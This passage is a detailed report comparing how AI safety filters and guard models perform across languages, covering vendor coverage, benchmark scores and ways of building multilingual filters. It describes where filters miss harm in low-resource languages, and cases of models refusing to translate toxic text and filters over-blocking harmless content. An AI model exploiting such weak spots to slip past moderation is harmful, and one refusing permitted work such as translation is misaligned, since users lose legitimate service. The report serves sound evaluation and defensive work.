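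The new filter did better in German than the old one had in English. That is a substantial improvement, but it does not show how German compares with English on the same filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still describes the 2024 model and gives an AUPRC for each kind of harm, such as 0.84 for self-harm and 0.75 for advice on illegal acts. Its only sentence on languages reports improved accuracy in forty of them. Because AUPRC summarizes performance across all thresholds, the insurer could not use even a good figure for Swahili to choose a threshold.

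Optional features often cover fewer languages than the main filter. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, three of them work only in English: a check for copyrighted text, a check that answers agree with the source documents, and the standard version of custom categories, which lets Azure customers train their own filter. The check against source documents would help an insurer whose assistant answers questions from policy documents, but not when its German and Kenyan customers write in their own languages. AWS's comparable check covers English, French and Spanish.

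The limit on custom categories matters most to the insurer for fraud, which Microsoft's standard categories don't cover. The insurer could build a custom category in English to catch customers who ask for help with a false accident report, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary with examples in other languages. AWS lets the insurer describe topics to block, and its Standard tier supports this in all three of the insurer's languages, though AWS has tuned it for English and German and only tested it for Swahili.

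## How well filters perform when measured language by language

Vendors list the languages their filters support but rarely publish a score for each one. The best evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who have found that both the amount of harmful text filters miss and the amount of harmless text they block differ greatly between languages. The headline scores from this research can mislead, because in some tests a filter that flagged everything would score very well.

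### The first broad test

In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of guard models on harmful text in many languages. They used seven existing test sets to evaluate four open models: Aegis-Defensive, MD-Judge and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard. They used Google Translate to translate the English-only sets into eight other languages, including German and Swahili.

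Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a scale where a perfect filter scores 100, MD-Judge fell from 85 in English to 35 in the other languages on one test set, while Llama Guard 3 fell only from 69 to 64. Scores also followed the amount of training data. The table shows Aegis-Defensive on three test sets, with Bengali and Swahili as the low-resource languages:

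| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85 | 83 | 78 | 67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69 | 64 | 61 | 52 |
| ToxicChat | 64 | 54 | 45 | 23 |

On XSafety, however, the same model scored 68 in English and 73 in the other languages. Every text in XSafety is harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100. Aegis-Defensive wrongly flagged a lot of harmless text in low-resource languages, but that could not lower its score on XSafety. Even when only half the texts are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

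### Missed harm and blocked harmless text

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, published both figures for commercial and open filters in English and seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia. They took 600 prompts from English safety tests, translated them by machine and had bilingual annotators correct the result. The published rates imply 251 harmless and 349 harmful prompts in each language, which makes it possible to calculate recall as well. Each cell gives recall first and then the false positive rate:

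| Filter | English | Indonesian | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 42% / 7% | 31% / 5% | 27% / 6% | 12% / 6% |
| OpenAI | 54% / 5% | 40% / 4% | 12% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Google Model Armor | 50% / 16% | 41% / 15% | 38% / 18% | 25% / 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% / 12% | 73% / 12% | 69% / 11% | 57% / 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70% / 9% | 65% / 10% | 76% / 45% | 65% / 36% |

The three commercial filters mostly missed more harmful text in other languages than in English, without blocking more harmless text. OpenAI's filter blocked nothing in Burmese, so a company that relied only on customer complaints to find problems with its filter would not hear of any there.

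Llama Guard 4 failed in the opposite way, wrongly flagging 45% of harmless Tamil prompts, five times its English rate and four times its predecessor's Tamil rate. Its F1 score barely reflects this, falling only from 79 in English to 73 in Tamil, because the filter also caught slightly more of the harmful prompts.

A lower threshold could fix some of these failures. OpenAI's filter ranks Indonesian prompts almost as well as English ones, with an AUPRC of 0.86 against 0.88, so a lower threshold could probably recover much of the recall it loses in Indonesian. No threshold would help in Burmese, where its AUPRC was 0.58, the same as random scores would get when 58% of the prompts are harmful.

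Neither Microsoft nor Google tested its filters in any of the seven languages, so the results show how poorly a filter can work in a language that it accepts but its developer has not tested. The filter versions date from 2025, and Google has upgraded its filters since.

The false positive rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. In another part of the test, native speakers wrote prompts about local places, festivals and public figures. On the English versions of the harmless prompts, Microsoft's filter had a false positive rate of 0.3% and OpenAI's had a rate of 0.1%. The rate evidently depends heavily on how closely harmless text resembles harmful text. An insurer's harmless messages, some of which mention suicides and fatal accidents, probably fall between the two sets of prompts in this respect.

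Filters do not perform equally well in German and English, even though German has far more training data than Tamil or Burmese. On GuardBench, an independent leaderboard with more than 30,000 prompts in each language, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model has an F1 of 78 in English, 68 in German and between 66 and 69 in French, Italian and Spanish.

Filters can also block too much in German. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters that check the steps taken by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools. Translating the material into German raised the false positive rate (the share of harmless steps blocked) of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 30B by 4.7 percentage points, almost as much as translating it into Amharic (5.0). Other filters with 12 to 30 billion parameters had smaller increases. For example, the rate for one copy of Google's Gemma 4 26B was 1.2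 points higher in Swahili than in English.

### Hate without hateful words

A filter may catch insults in a language and still miss hostility expressed politely. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests this in 11 languages with HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose cases native-speaking experts wrote or validated. The harmful cases are hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults. The harmless cases are sentences that only look hateful, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

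The two larger guard models in the test were Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, a model trained for moderation in 17 languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

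The test writes Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do informally, rather than in the usual Devanagari script. Both models barely distinguish hateful from harmless text in this kind of Hindi. Qwen3Guard flags 23% of the hateful cases and 20% of the harmless ones, and PolyGuard flags 60% and 57%. Both models have their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, so that measure alone would make Hindi look like the language they handle best. PolyGuard also does badly in Arabic, where it flags more harmless text than in any other language and misses more hate than in any language except Hindi.

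Native-speaking annotators could usually tell the hateful cases from the harmless ones. In Arabic, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) was 0.86. The comparable figure for a filter is how reliably it ranks hateful cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. Both models scored 0.59 in Arabic. In German, the annotators scored 0.91 and the models 0.77 to 0.78.

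A bigger model helped most languages but barely helped the worst-served ones, so the gap between them widened. Averaged over the other nine languages, this ranking score rose from 0.65 in a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.81 in the 8-billion version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

The share of harmless text that each of the two bigger models flagged varied between languages no more than chance would produce, but the share of hate each missed varied clearly more than that. The hate figures rest on only about 20 sentence templates per language, which limits their precision. The models' makers designed them to judge requests to an assistant, not hate speech in general. The researchers run or advise a company that develops moderation systems, so they have an interest in the result, though they tested none of its products.

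### Ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models on conversations set in six African countries. The conversations were based on questions from 155 local experts, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The tested models had to tell the two conversations apart.

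The researchers ran the test in English, then with the conversation translated into one of ten African languages, and finally with the rules translated too. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models:

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
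| DynaGuard 8B | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

If half the conversations broke the rules, as the design suggests, a filter that flagged everything would score about 67. Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard scored lower than that even in English, partly because they were built to apply their own fixed categories rather than a company's rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read the customer's rules, did very well in English but lost at least 12 points when the conversation was in an African language. NeMoGuard, a guard model not in the table, caught only about 1% of violations in that setting.

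Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost a further 30 points when the rules were in other languages. An insurer that writes its own filter rules should therefore start with an English version, much as it would with a system prompt.

Poor translation may explain some of the loss from translating the rules. Google Translate produced all the African-language text, and an automatic check of its quality gave the Igbo rules an average of 43 out of 100 and the Swahili rules 93. The researchers discarded any pair of rules and conversation in which either scored below 70, but a native speaker reviewed only 20 pairs in each of four languages.

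Swahili fared best. With English rules, the models misjudged 19% of Swahili conversations, compared with 41% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. With translated rules, they misjudged 24% of Swahili conversations. Poor translation probably does not explain the Ewe result, because the Ewe texts scored above 95 on the same automatic check, although that check may be less reliable in Ewe. For the insurer, the Swahili results are better than general warnings about low-resource languages might suggest, but the models still misjudged about one Swahili conversation in five.

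### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

A filter with customised rules can also judge the same text differently when only the language of the rules changes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested for this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026). It used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three models answered all 60 versions, and three filters checked the answers against a policy that Mozilla wrote in both languages. The policy required, for example, that answers recognise the danger of detention and recommend professional advice on legal questions.

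Ideally, a guardrail would judge an answer the same way under two policies with the same meaning. The guardrail Glider, which uses a five-point scale, gave scores at least two points apart for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that Mozilla used as a guardrail to give yes-or-no verdicts, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. The third guardrail, FlowJudge, gave scores two points apart in at most 3.3% of cases.

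FlowJudge gave nearly every answer a high score, which makes its stability less impressive. It was also more lenient, especially in Farsi, than a Farsi-speaking researcher who rated the same answers. Its scores for Mistral Small's answers were on average 1.2 points higher than hers in Farsi and 0.4 points higher in English. Glider was harsher than the researcher in both languages.

The guardrail, GPT-5-nano, wrongly rejected answers in English as well as Farsi. The researcher accepted all 30 of Mistral Small's English answers, but the guardrail rejected 11 of them under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. She rejected 2 of the Farsi answers, while the guardrail rejected 7 under the English policy and 5 under the Farsi one. One Farsi answer that it rejected concerned a new law in Croatia under which the authorities wanted an asylum seeker to unlock a phone. GPT-5-nano classified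 the answer as help with evading the police, apparently in part because it confused the user's question with the assistant's reply.

The guardrails also invented content in their explanations, more often when Farsi was involved. Glider criticised one answer for names that did not appear in it, and in another case treated the user as Syrian although the question mentioned no nationality. Such explanations could easily mislead a reviewer who did not read the original Farsi.

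The exact rates are uncertain because the evaluation used 30 questions, one human rater and only a single run for Glider and FlowJudge. Some of Glider's changes may be random variation. Mozilla has also published a larger evaluation, described in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, in which native speakers scored 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto.

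### A memoir left partly untranslated

Blocked text can be easy to overlook when software processes a long document. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier held prisoner in Austria for 11 years. The memoir, completed in 1724, is in Ottoman Turkish, an extinct language with few digital resources. Gemini left 208 of its 755 sentences (27%) untranslated on the first pass, and 174 (23%) were still untranslated after a second attempt.

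Tekgürler then ran a published German translation of the same book through the same process to test whether the language was causing the blocks. Gemini left 21% of the German sentences untranslated after the first pass and 19% after the second. The blocks also clustered in the same parts of the story, such as the capture, the escape and a love affair. Tekgürler concluded that the filter was responding to the content rather than to the scarcity of Ottoman Turkish text.

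The German result supports this conclusion, but the remaining difference of four points is hard to interpret. The German version was divided into 1,699 sentences, more than twice as many, so each contained less of the story and was less likely to trigger the filter. The reasons for blocking also differed somewhat, with sexual content alone accounting for 34% of the blocked German sentences and 21% of the Ottoman ones.

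Language clearly contributed in at least one case. A sentence about shackling a prisoner at a blacksmith's workshop was the only one flagged in all four categories, including sexual content. The Ottoman word for a workshop, *kerhâne*, means a brothel in modern Turkish. Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge" when the adjustable filters were off, so the error apparently came from the filter rather than the model.

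The 27% is not a current rate, because Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this kind of error is still relevant to an insurer that translates witness statements. The filter blocked a sentence in which the narrator accuses a man of sexual assault, classing it as sexually explicit. A German claims handler could receive a fluent translation of a Kenyan customer's statement and not notice that the sentence describing the attack was missing.

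### Dialects and mixed languages

Filters can also treat dialects of the same language unequally. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts a 2019 finding that classifiers trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in the training data linked features of the dialect with offensiveness, and the classifiers learned that link. A shortage of English data cannot be the main reason for the disparity.

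Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, borrows from Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 filters on 1,341 Singlish texts and their Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations. One harmless expression of frustration mentions jumping onto the tracks of Singapore's metro, and most of the filters flagged it as serious self-harm.

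Here are the F1 scores of four of the filters:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 67 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79 | 69 | 39 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 61 | 54 | 66 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83 |

AWS's filter and WildGuard scored very low in Tamil, which means they caught almost no harmful content. AWS's results in Chinese and Tamil suggest that the researchers used the filter's Classic tier, which supports neither language.

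The high scores are less informative. Since 76.6% of the texts are harmful, a filter that flagged every text would score about 87, slightly more than any of the 13 filters achieved in any language. Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil, where Tasawong and colleagues found that it flagged 45% of harmless prompts. Its good score on this test may well come from the same over-flagging. The test is also harder on some filters than on others, because about a fifth of the texts came from a search for texts that five filters, including those of Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS, got wrong.

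In the 2024 test by Yang and colleagues, filters did not consistently do worse on harmful requests that mixed languages than on those in a single language other than English. MD-Judge's F1 was 92 in English, 37 in the other languages and 50 in the mixture, while Llama Guard 3 scored 80, 77 and 75. All the requests were harmful, so these figures don't measure how often a filter blocks a harmless mixed message. The insurer would have to measure that itself, perhaps with messages in Sheng, the Kenyan slang that combines Swahili and English.

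### Training data, script and the kind of harm

The amount of training data explains many of the differences, but a filter can still do badly in a language it was trained on. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include Arabic and Hindi, its two weakest in the HateCheck comparison.

An unfamiliar script is another plausible cause. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a newer filter's training data was designed to prevent a "script-to-label shortcut", in which non-Latin letters alone raise the score for harm. Llama Guard 4's results in Tamil and Burmese look like such a shortcut. However, the same filter wrongly flagged only 11% of harmless prompts in Thai, which also has its own script, and 26% in Tagalog, which uses Latin letters. The Hindi results suggest that the combination of language and script matters. PolyGuard was trained on Hindi, but perhaps on little of it in Latin letters.

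For some kinds of harm, language matters less than local knowledge, because a filter that has never encountered a taboo will not recognise a breach of it in any language. Tasawong and colleagues tested filters on requests for content that breaks local taboos, such as a blog post telling people in Myanmar that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism. Average AUPRC on these requests was about 36 points lower than on prompts about local places and festivals, in English as well as in the Southeast Asian languages. The true difference is probably smaller, because the study counted ambiguous requests as harmless, which left fewer harmful ones, and AUPRC tends to fall when harmful texts are rarer.

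Between English and the Southeast Asian languages, average AUPRC fell by 5.7 points on corrected translations of English tests and by 6.1 points on prompts that native speakers wrote, so carefully translated tests showed nearly the same language gap. Uncorrected machine translation could mislead in either direction. Garbled requests that are no longer harmful would make a filter look worse than it is. But PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were trained heavily on machine-translated English examples, so they may classify translated test messages more accurately than messages from real customers.

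A test translated from English also contains only the topics and expressions that its English-speaking writers thought of. It would not include the Singlish remark about the metro tracks, and a Swahili version would lack the phrases Kenyans use when they are merely exasperated.

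## Ways to build a filter for more languages

A company whose filter is weak in Swahili can wait for its vendor to improve it or look for a filter that covers more languages. Developers extend filters to more languages in four main ways: they translate each message into English, train on translated examples, train on a few languages and rely on the filter to generalize to the rest, or adapt the training data to local culture and law. These methods make it fairly easy to claim coverage of 100 languages or more, but much of the evidence that the filters work in smaller languages comes from translated tests.

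### Translating the message and filtering the translation

The filter in *X-Guard* covers 132 languages with a single classifier that reads English. Software first identifies the language of a message, and a translation model turns any text that isn't in English into English. The classifier then writes a short assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe.

This method needs no labelled examples in Swahili or Nepali. The developers trained the classifier on about 100,000 English examples, labelled by a vote among several AI models. They also trained an existing translation model, which already handled about 50 languages, on a million more translated texts, because they suspected it had seen too little harmful text to translate such text well.

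The system correctly classified 97.2% of 500 English texts, but only 70.4% of their machine translations into 132 languages. The classifier is the same for every language, so translation probably causes most of the drop in accuracy. The system did not always do well in widely used languages. Its accuracy was 85% in Hindi and 83% in German but only 70% in French, where Llama Guard 3 reached 87%.

A fluent translation can leave out what makes a message unsafe. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do I pick a lock?", which becomes "How do I open the lock?" when translated into Hindi and back. By the standards of the paper's filter, the original question is unsafe because picking a lock means opening it without the key, while the new one is safe because anyone with a stiff lock might ask it. French has a specific verb for picking a lock, *crocheter*, and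 the question comes back from French intact. If somebody asked in Hindi how to pick a lock and the translator made the same mistake when translating into English, even a perfect English filter would let the message through.

Slang is especially easy to mistranslate. The German phrase *jemanden um die Ecke bringen* literally means "to bring somebody round the corner", but it is slang for killing them. The X-Guard paper acknowledges that its system has trouble with slang and with harms specific to a culture.

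Translation does better in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study that used toxic and harmless texts that people had written and labelled in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier separated toxic from harmless texts better than the best classifier that read the original text but had not trained on similar data. Where a classifier had trained on similar data, translation did better in only 3 of 7 languages. Translation also helped less in languages with less text online, which most need better filters.

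The Meta researchers found that language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic text. A filter that then checked the refusal instead of the message would find nothing harmful. Extra training in translation made refusals rarer, but it could also make toxic text harder to detect in low-resource languages.

Translation also adds a delay, because the classifier cannot start until the translator has finished. X-Guard's classifier takes further time to write out its assessment before giving a verdict. A support assistant needs both the customer's message and its own answer checked, so if translation took 0.4 seconds and classification 0.6 (invented figures), every exchange would take two seconds longer. An assistant that displays its answer word by word would have to hold back at least a sentence at a time for checking.

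### Training on machine-translated examples

A developer can instead translate the training examples once, so the finished filter can process each language directly. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. AI models labelled the English texts, and each translation kept the label of its original. The researchers then fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

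Copying labels to translated training data causes errors when the translation changes the meaning. If "How do I pick a lock?" becomes the Hindi for "How do I open the lock?" but keeps the label "unsafe", the filter can learn to block a harmless question from a driver who has locked herself out of her car. Mistranslating a user's message can also let harm through.

Kumar and colleagues had three people check each of 50 samples per language. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the original and the translation (an agreement of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But individual raters agreed with each other only moderately (0.46), so many of the labels are debatable even before translation.

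The best version of PolyGuard had an F1 of 87 for harmful requests on its developers' translated test, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3. It still did worse outside English on other tests, scoring 86 compared with 94 in English on MultiJail, and 83 compared with 91 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic texts. Independent tests have also found it weak in Arabic, one of its 17 training languages.

In its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team claims far wider coverage of 119 languages and dialects, as many as the Qwen3 models on which it built the filter. The safety training was much narrower. Nearly half of the 1.19 million samples are in Chinese or English, about 36,000 are in German, and only 5.6% are in languages outside the top 13. The team translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so for roughly 100 of the 119, the filter probably depends on transfer from other languages.

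Qwen3Guard labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe, and the customer decides whether to treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On seven English tests of prompts, the largest model has a reported average F1 of 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0. But the 90.0 average uses whichever mode did better on each test. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, which is more realistic because a customer has to choose one mode for live messages. One version of Qwen3Guard can also check an answer token by token as the assistant writes it, which is a practical advantage for live chat.

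Translated data can make a filter worse. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to translate Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil as extra training data. A filter trained on the Singlish comments alone had an F1 of 51 on a Tamil test. Adding the translations lowered the score to 23, and training on the Tamil translations alone gave 21. After reading some of the translations, the researchers suspected they had softened toxic comments or gotten their context wrong.

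### Training on a few languages and relying on transfer

If languages share internal states inside a model, a developer may not need examples in all of them. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a filter on 13 languages and offer it for 100. They started with XLM-R, a model that learned from text in 100 languages and converts each sentence into a list of numbers. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and calculated a position for each:

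position of a language = average of the number lists for its sentences

Languages that XLM-R represents similarly have positions close together. Bansal and Mishra used an algorithm called k-means to group the languages by position into eight clusters. From each cluster, they chose one or two languages that they considered well-resourced. They then translated about 30,000 English safety examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R on the result.

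Both German and Swahili are among the 13. The larger version of CREST has about half a billion parameters, and Bansal and Mishra say it runs more than ten times as fast as large guard models. The table shows its average F1 on six safety tests:

| Language | Used in training? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 86.3 |
| German | Yes | 85.7 |
| Spanish | Yes | 85.6 |
| French | No | 86.1 |
| Portuguese | No | 85.3 |
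| Javanese | No | 86.3 |
| Afrikaans | No | 84.0 |
| Hausa | No | 83.9 |
| Icelandic | No | 82.6 |

The filter averaged 84.8 across the 11 low-resource languages in the comparison that it wasn't trained on, less than 2 points below its English score. In some cases, training on a different language worked as well as training on the target language. In Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India, a version trained only on Sindhi scored 85.6, while one trained only on Hindi scored 86.1.

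It is less clear how much the clustering contributes. In Hindi's own cluster, training on Hindi scored 86.3 and training on Chinese scored 82.7. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, Chinese led by less than a point. Training on both languages beat training on either one in both clusters, so variety may matter as much as choosing a closely related language. Joshi and colleagues also found that adding training languages helped, without using clustering. Across 17 languages, F1 on harmful prompts rose from 79 to 84 when they went from two training languages to four, but by only one more point when they went from four to twelve.

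CREST's scores are also even across languages partly because of the tests. All the non-English versions were machine translations, like the training data, and some of the sets contain no harmless prompts. JBB-Behaviors is more demanding because it pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones. CREST scored 78 there in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai, where a filter that blocked every message would score 67.

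Results on data with local cultural judgements were mixed. On one such dataset, Cultural Kaleidoscope, the larger CREST model scored 57 and the smaller one scored 69.

### Adapting the data to local culture and law

None of these methods adds harms that the original English writers did not think of. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 safety tests in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and concluded that the tests, too, often miss harm specific to a culture.

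Nvidia built the CultureGuard pipeline to adapt English examples to other cultures automatically. It uses the same English source data as CREST. A language model picks out the quarter of the examples tied to a particular place, and another model rewrites them for each target culture. For example, a request for a fake American Social Security card becomes one for a fake Aadhaar card, the Indian identity document. Four models then label the new version, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority label matches the original. Google Translate turns the text into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish or Thai.

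The pipeline next translates each text back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. This removes the faulty Hindi lock question, but it also leaves the filter without a Hindi example of lock-picking. Enough of these deletions would remove the expressions that are hardest to translate.

Joshi and colleagues used the pipeline to produce 386,661 samples in nine languages without human labelling, then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The model's average F1 across several multilingual tests was 84.2, compared with 83.1 for PolyGuard. Cultural adaptation raised the average by only 1.1 points over plain translation. The largest gain, 4 points, came on PolyGuard's test prompts, which are translated from English. The benefit may therefore come partly from more varied training text, not only from better knowledge of local harms. Because the pipeline rewrites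 samples in English and uses a fixed list of harms, it can replace an identity card with a local equivalent but is unlikely to cover a taboo missing from the list.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with regulations instead. They used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines in their original languages. For each rule, they generated a request that breaks it and a similar one that does not, then rewrote both with local institutions and official phrasing. They did this in each language without machine translation. Five AI models labelled the resulting texts, and the researchers kept the approximately 51,000 on which at least four models agreed. The current version has 13 language settings, including German and two kinds of French, while what appears to be an earlier version, *ML-Bench&Guard*, listed 14 languages.

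They used 31,000 of the texts to train BabelGuard. Its larger version can also check a message against rules that a customer supplies. For example, an insurer could use it to block requests for help with a false accident report. On the harder requests, the larger version had an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.08 for the largest Qwen3Guard model. The comparison is unfair to Qwen3Guard because, unlike the other two filters, it did not receive the rule that applied to each request.

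BabelGuard's other results are more mixed. It wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless requests in that group, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged almost none. It also caught only 49% of harmful answers. On six existing multilingual test sets, which are probably a fairer comparison, it averaged 0.82, against 0.77 for PolyGuard and 0.69 for Qwen3Guard. Zhao and colleagues stress that the test measures whether a text breaks the extracted rules, not whether a company complies with the law.

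The LionGuard 2 filter, which the Singapore government uses in its own services, relies mostly on text that local people wrote. Its training set has only 26,207 texts, 78% of them comments from Singaporean online forums. Tan and colleagues chose the three AI models whose labels best matched those of six human annotators, and kept only comments on which the models' labels matched. An OpenAI model converts each text into numbers, and a very small classifier uses those numbers to label it. The developers can retrain the classifier in under two minutes, and the whole filter processes about 300 tokens a second on an ordinary processor.

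Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80, while training on public English datasets alone gave 45. This is the clearest evidence for local data from any of these projects, although it applies to only one city-state. On the Singlish test from *Lost in Localization*, LionGuard 2 scored 88, ahead of every other filter Tan and colleagues compared. However, a filter that flagged everything would have scored about 87.

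The training set had no texts entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so LionGuard 2 also depends on transfer between languages. That worked fairly well in Chinese and Malay, but in Tamil the filter scored 67, below Google Model Armor's 73. The scores depend heavily on the model that converts text into numbers. Replacing OpenAI's model with one from Cohere reduced the Tamil score to 4.

### Comparing the coverage claims

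| Filter | Languages claimed | Training data | Speed | Evidence outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 132 | 100,000 English examples and a million translations | Two models in sequence | Almost entirely translated tests |
| PolyGuard | 17 | 1.91 million samples, mostly translated | One model, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Translated tests and some original texts |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 1.19 million samples, nearly half Chinese or English | One model, with a version for live answers | Outside tests in a minority of its languages |
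| CREST | 100 | 30,000 English examples, translated into 12 languages | Over 10 times as fast as large guard models | Mostly translated tests |
| CultureGuard | 9, plus transfer | 386,661 adapted and translated samples | One model, 8 billion parameters | Translated tests and existing multilingual sets |
| BabelGuard | 13 | 31,000 texts generated in each language's own words | 1.5 times as fast as a similar conventional model | Its own generated test and six existing sets |
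| LionGuard 2 | 4, Tamil only partly | 26,207 texts, mostly local | About 300 tokens a second without a graphics chip | Local tests, some by native speakers |

X-Guard's accuracy across 132 languages was measured only on translated tests, as were CREST's scores in the table of trained and untrained languages. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a filter from the software company ServiceNow, also uses only translated tests for its eight non-English languages, including German.

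The insurer can choose among several filters trained directly on German. For Swahili, CREST is the obvious candidate, since its smaller version is free to download and its training data included translated Swahili. The insurer could also copy LionGuard's approach and train a small classifier on real Kenyan messages, including some in Sheng. It would first need to check that the underlying model represents Swahili well, because a few thousand good examples may not make up for a model that handles the language as poorly as Cohere's handled Tamil.

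## Test prompts and graders in each language

Almost every measurement of a model or filter in Swahili depends on the test prompts and on the grader, the person or program that judges the results. Either can be worse in Swahili than in English. A badly translated prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful, and a weak grader may mark a harmful answer as harmless. Both errors make an assistant look safer than it is. Other errors make it look less safe, such as when a grader marks a harmless answer as harmful.

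### Four ways to produce a prompt

Suppose the insurer's English test includes a request to forge a letter from the DVLA, the agency that registers vehicles in Britain. There are four ways to get a Swahili prompt for the same purpose:

| Method | What the Swahili prompt asks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | A forged DVLA letter, in whatever Swahili the program produces | The program may garble or soften the request |
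| Human translation | A forged DVLA letter, in good Swahili | Few Kenyans have any use for one |
| Adaptation | A forged letter from the NTSA, Kenya's transport authority | The test still covers only harms that the English writers thought of |
| Writing by native speakers | Whatever a dishonest Kenyan customer might want, perhaps a fake receipt from the mobile payment service M-Pesa | It is slow and expensive, and there may be no English equivalent for comparison |

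Machine translation is the cheapest method, but it has particular trouble with harmful text. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), which extends an English safety test to other languages, reports that some language models responded to the prompts instead of translating them, so the researchers turned to dedicated translation programs. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe material in another test set, SafetyBench, and altered some of the unsafe answers. Altered translations are harder to notice than refusals and can stay in a test for years.

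Newer methods check and repair the translations automatically. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, did this for seven sets of safety, conversation and mathematics tasks in 11 languages. After repair, the two parts that needed it contained 99.94% of the intended translations. That figure measures completeness, so it doesn't show how many are accurate.

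Human translators cost more. For XSafety, Wang and colleagues hired professionals and spent $3,000 on two rounds of proofreading. They also removed sentences tied to Chinese culture from the source text so that the prompts would suit every language. This makes languages easier to compare, but the local content might have revealed other problems. Human translators make mistakes too, and even MultiJail contains mistranslated prompts.

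Adaptation, which researchers often call transcreation, needs people who know the country as well as the language. RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, paid these people between $19 and $54 an hour. Native collection can be an even larger project. AfriHate, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, involved more than 20 institutions.

### How LinguaSafe combined the methods

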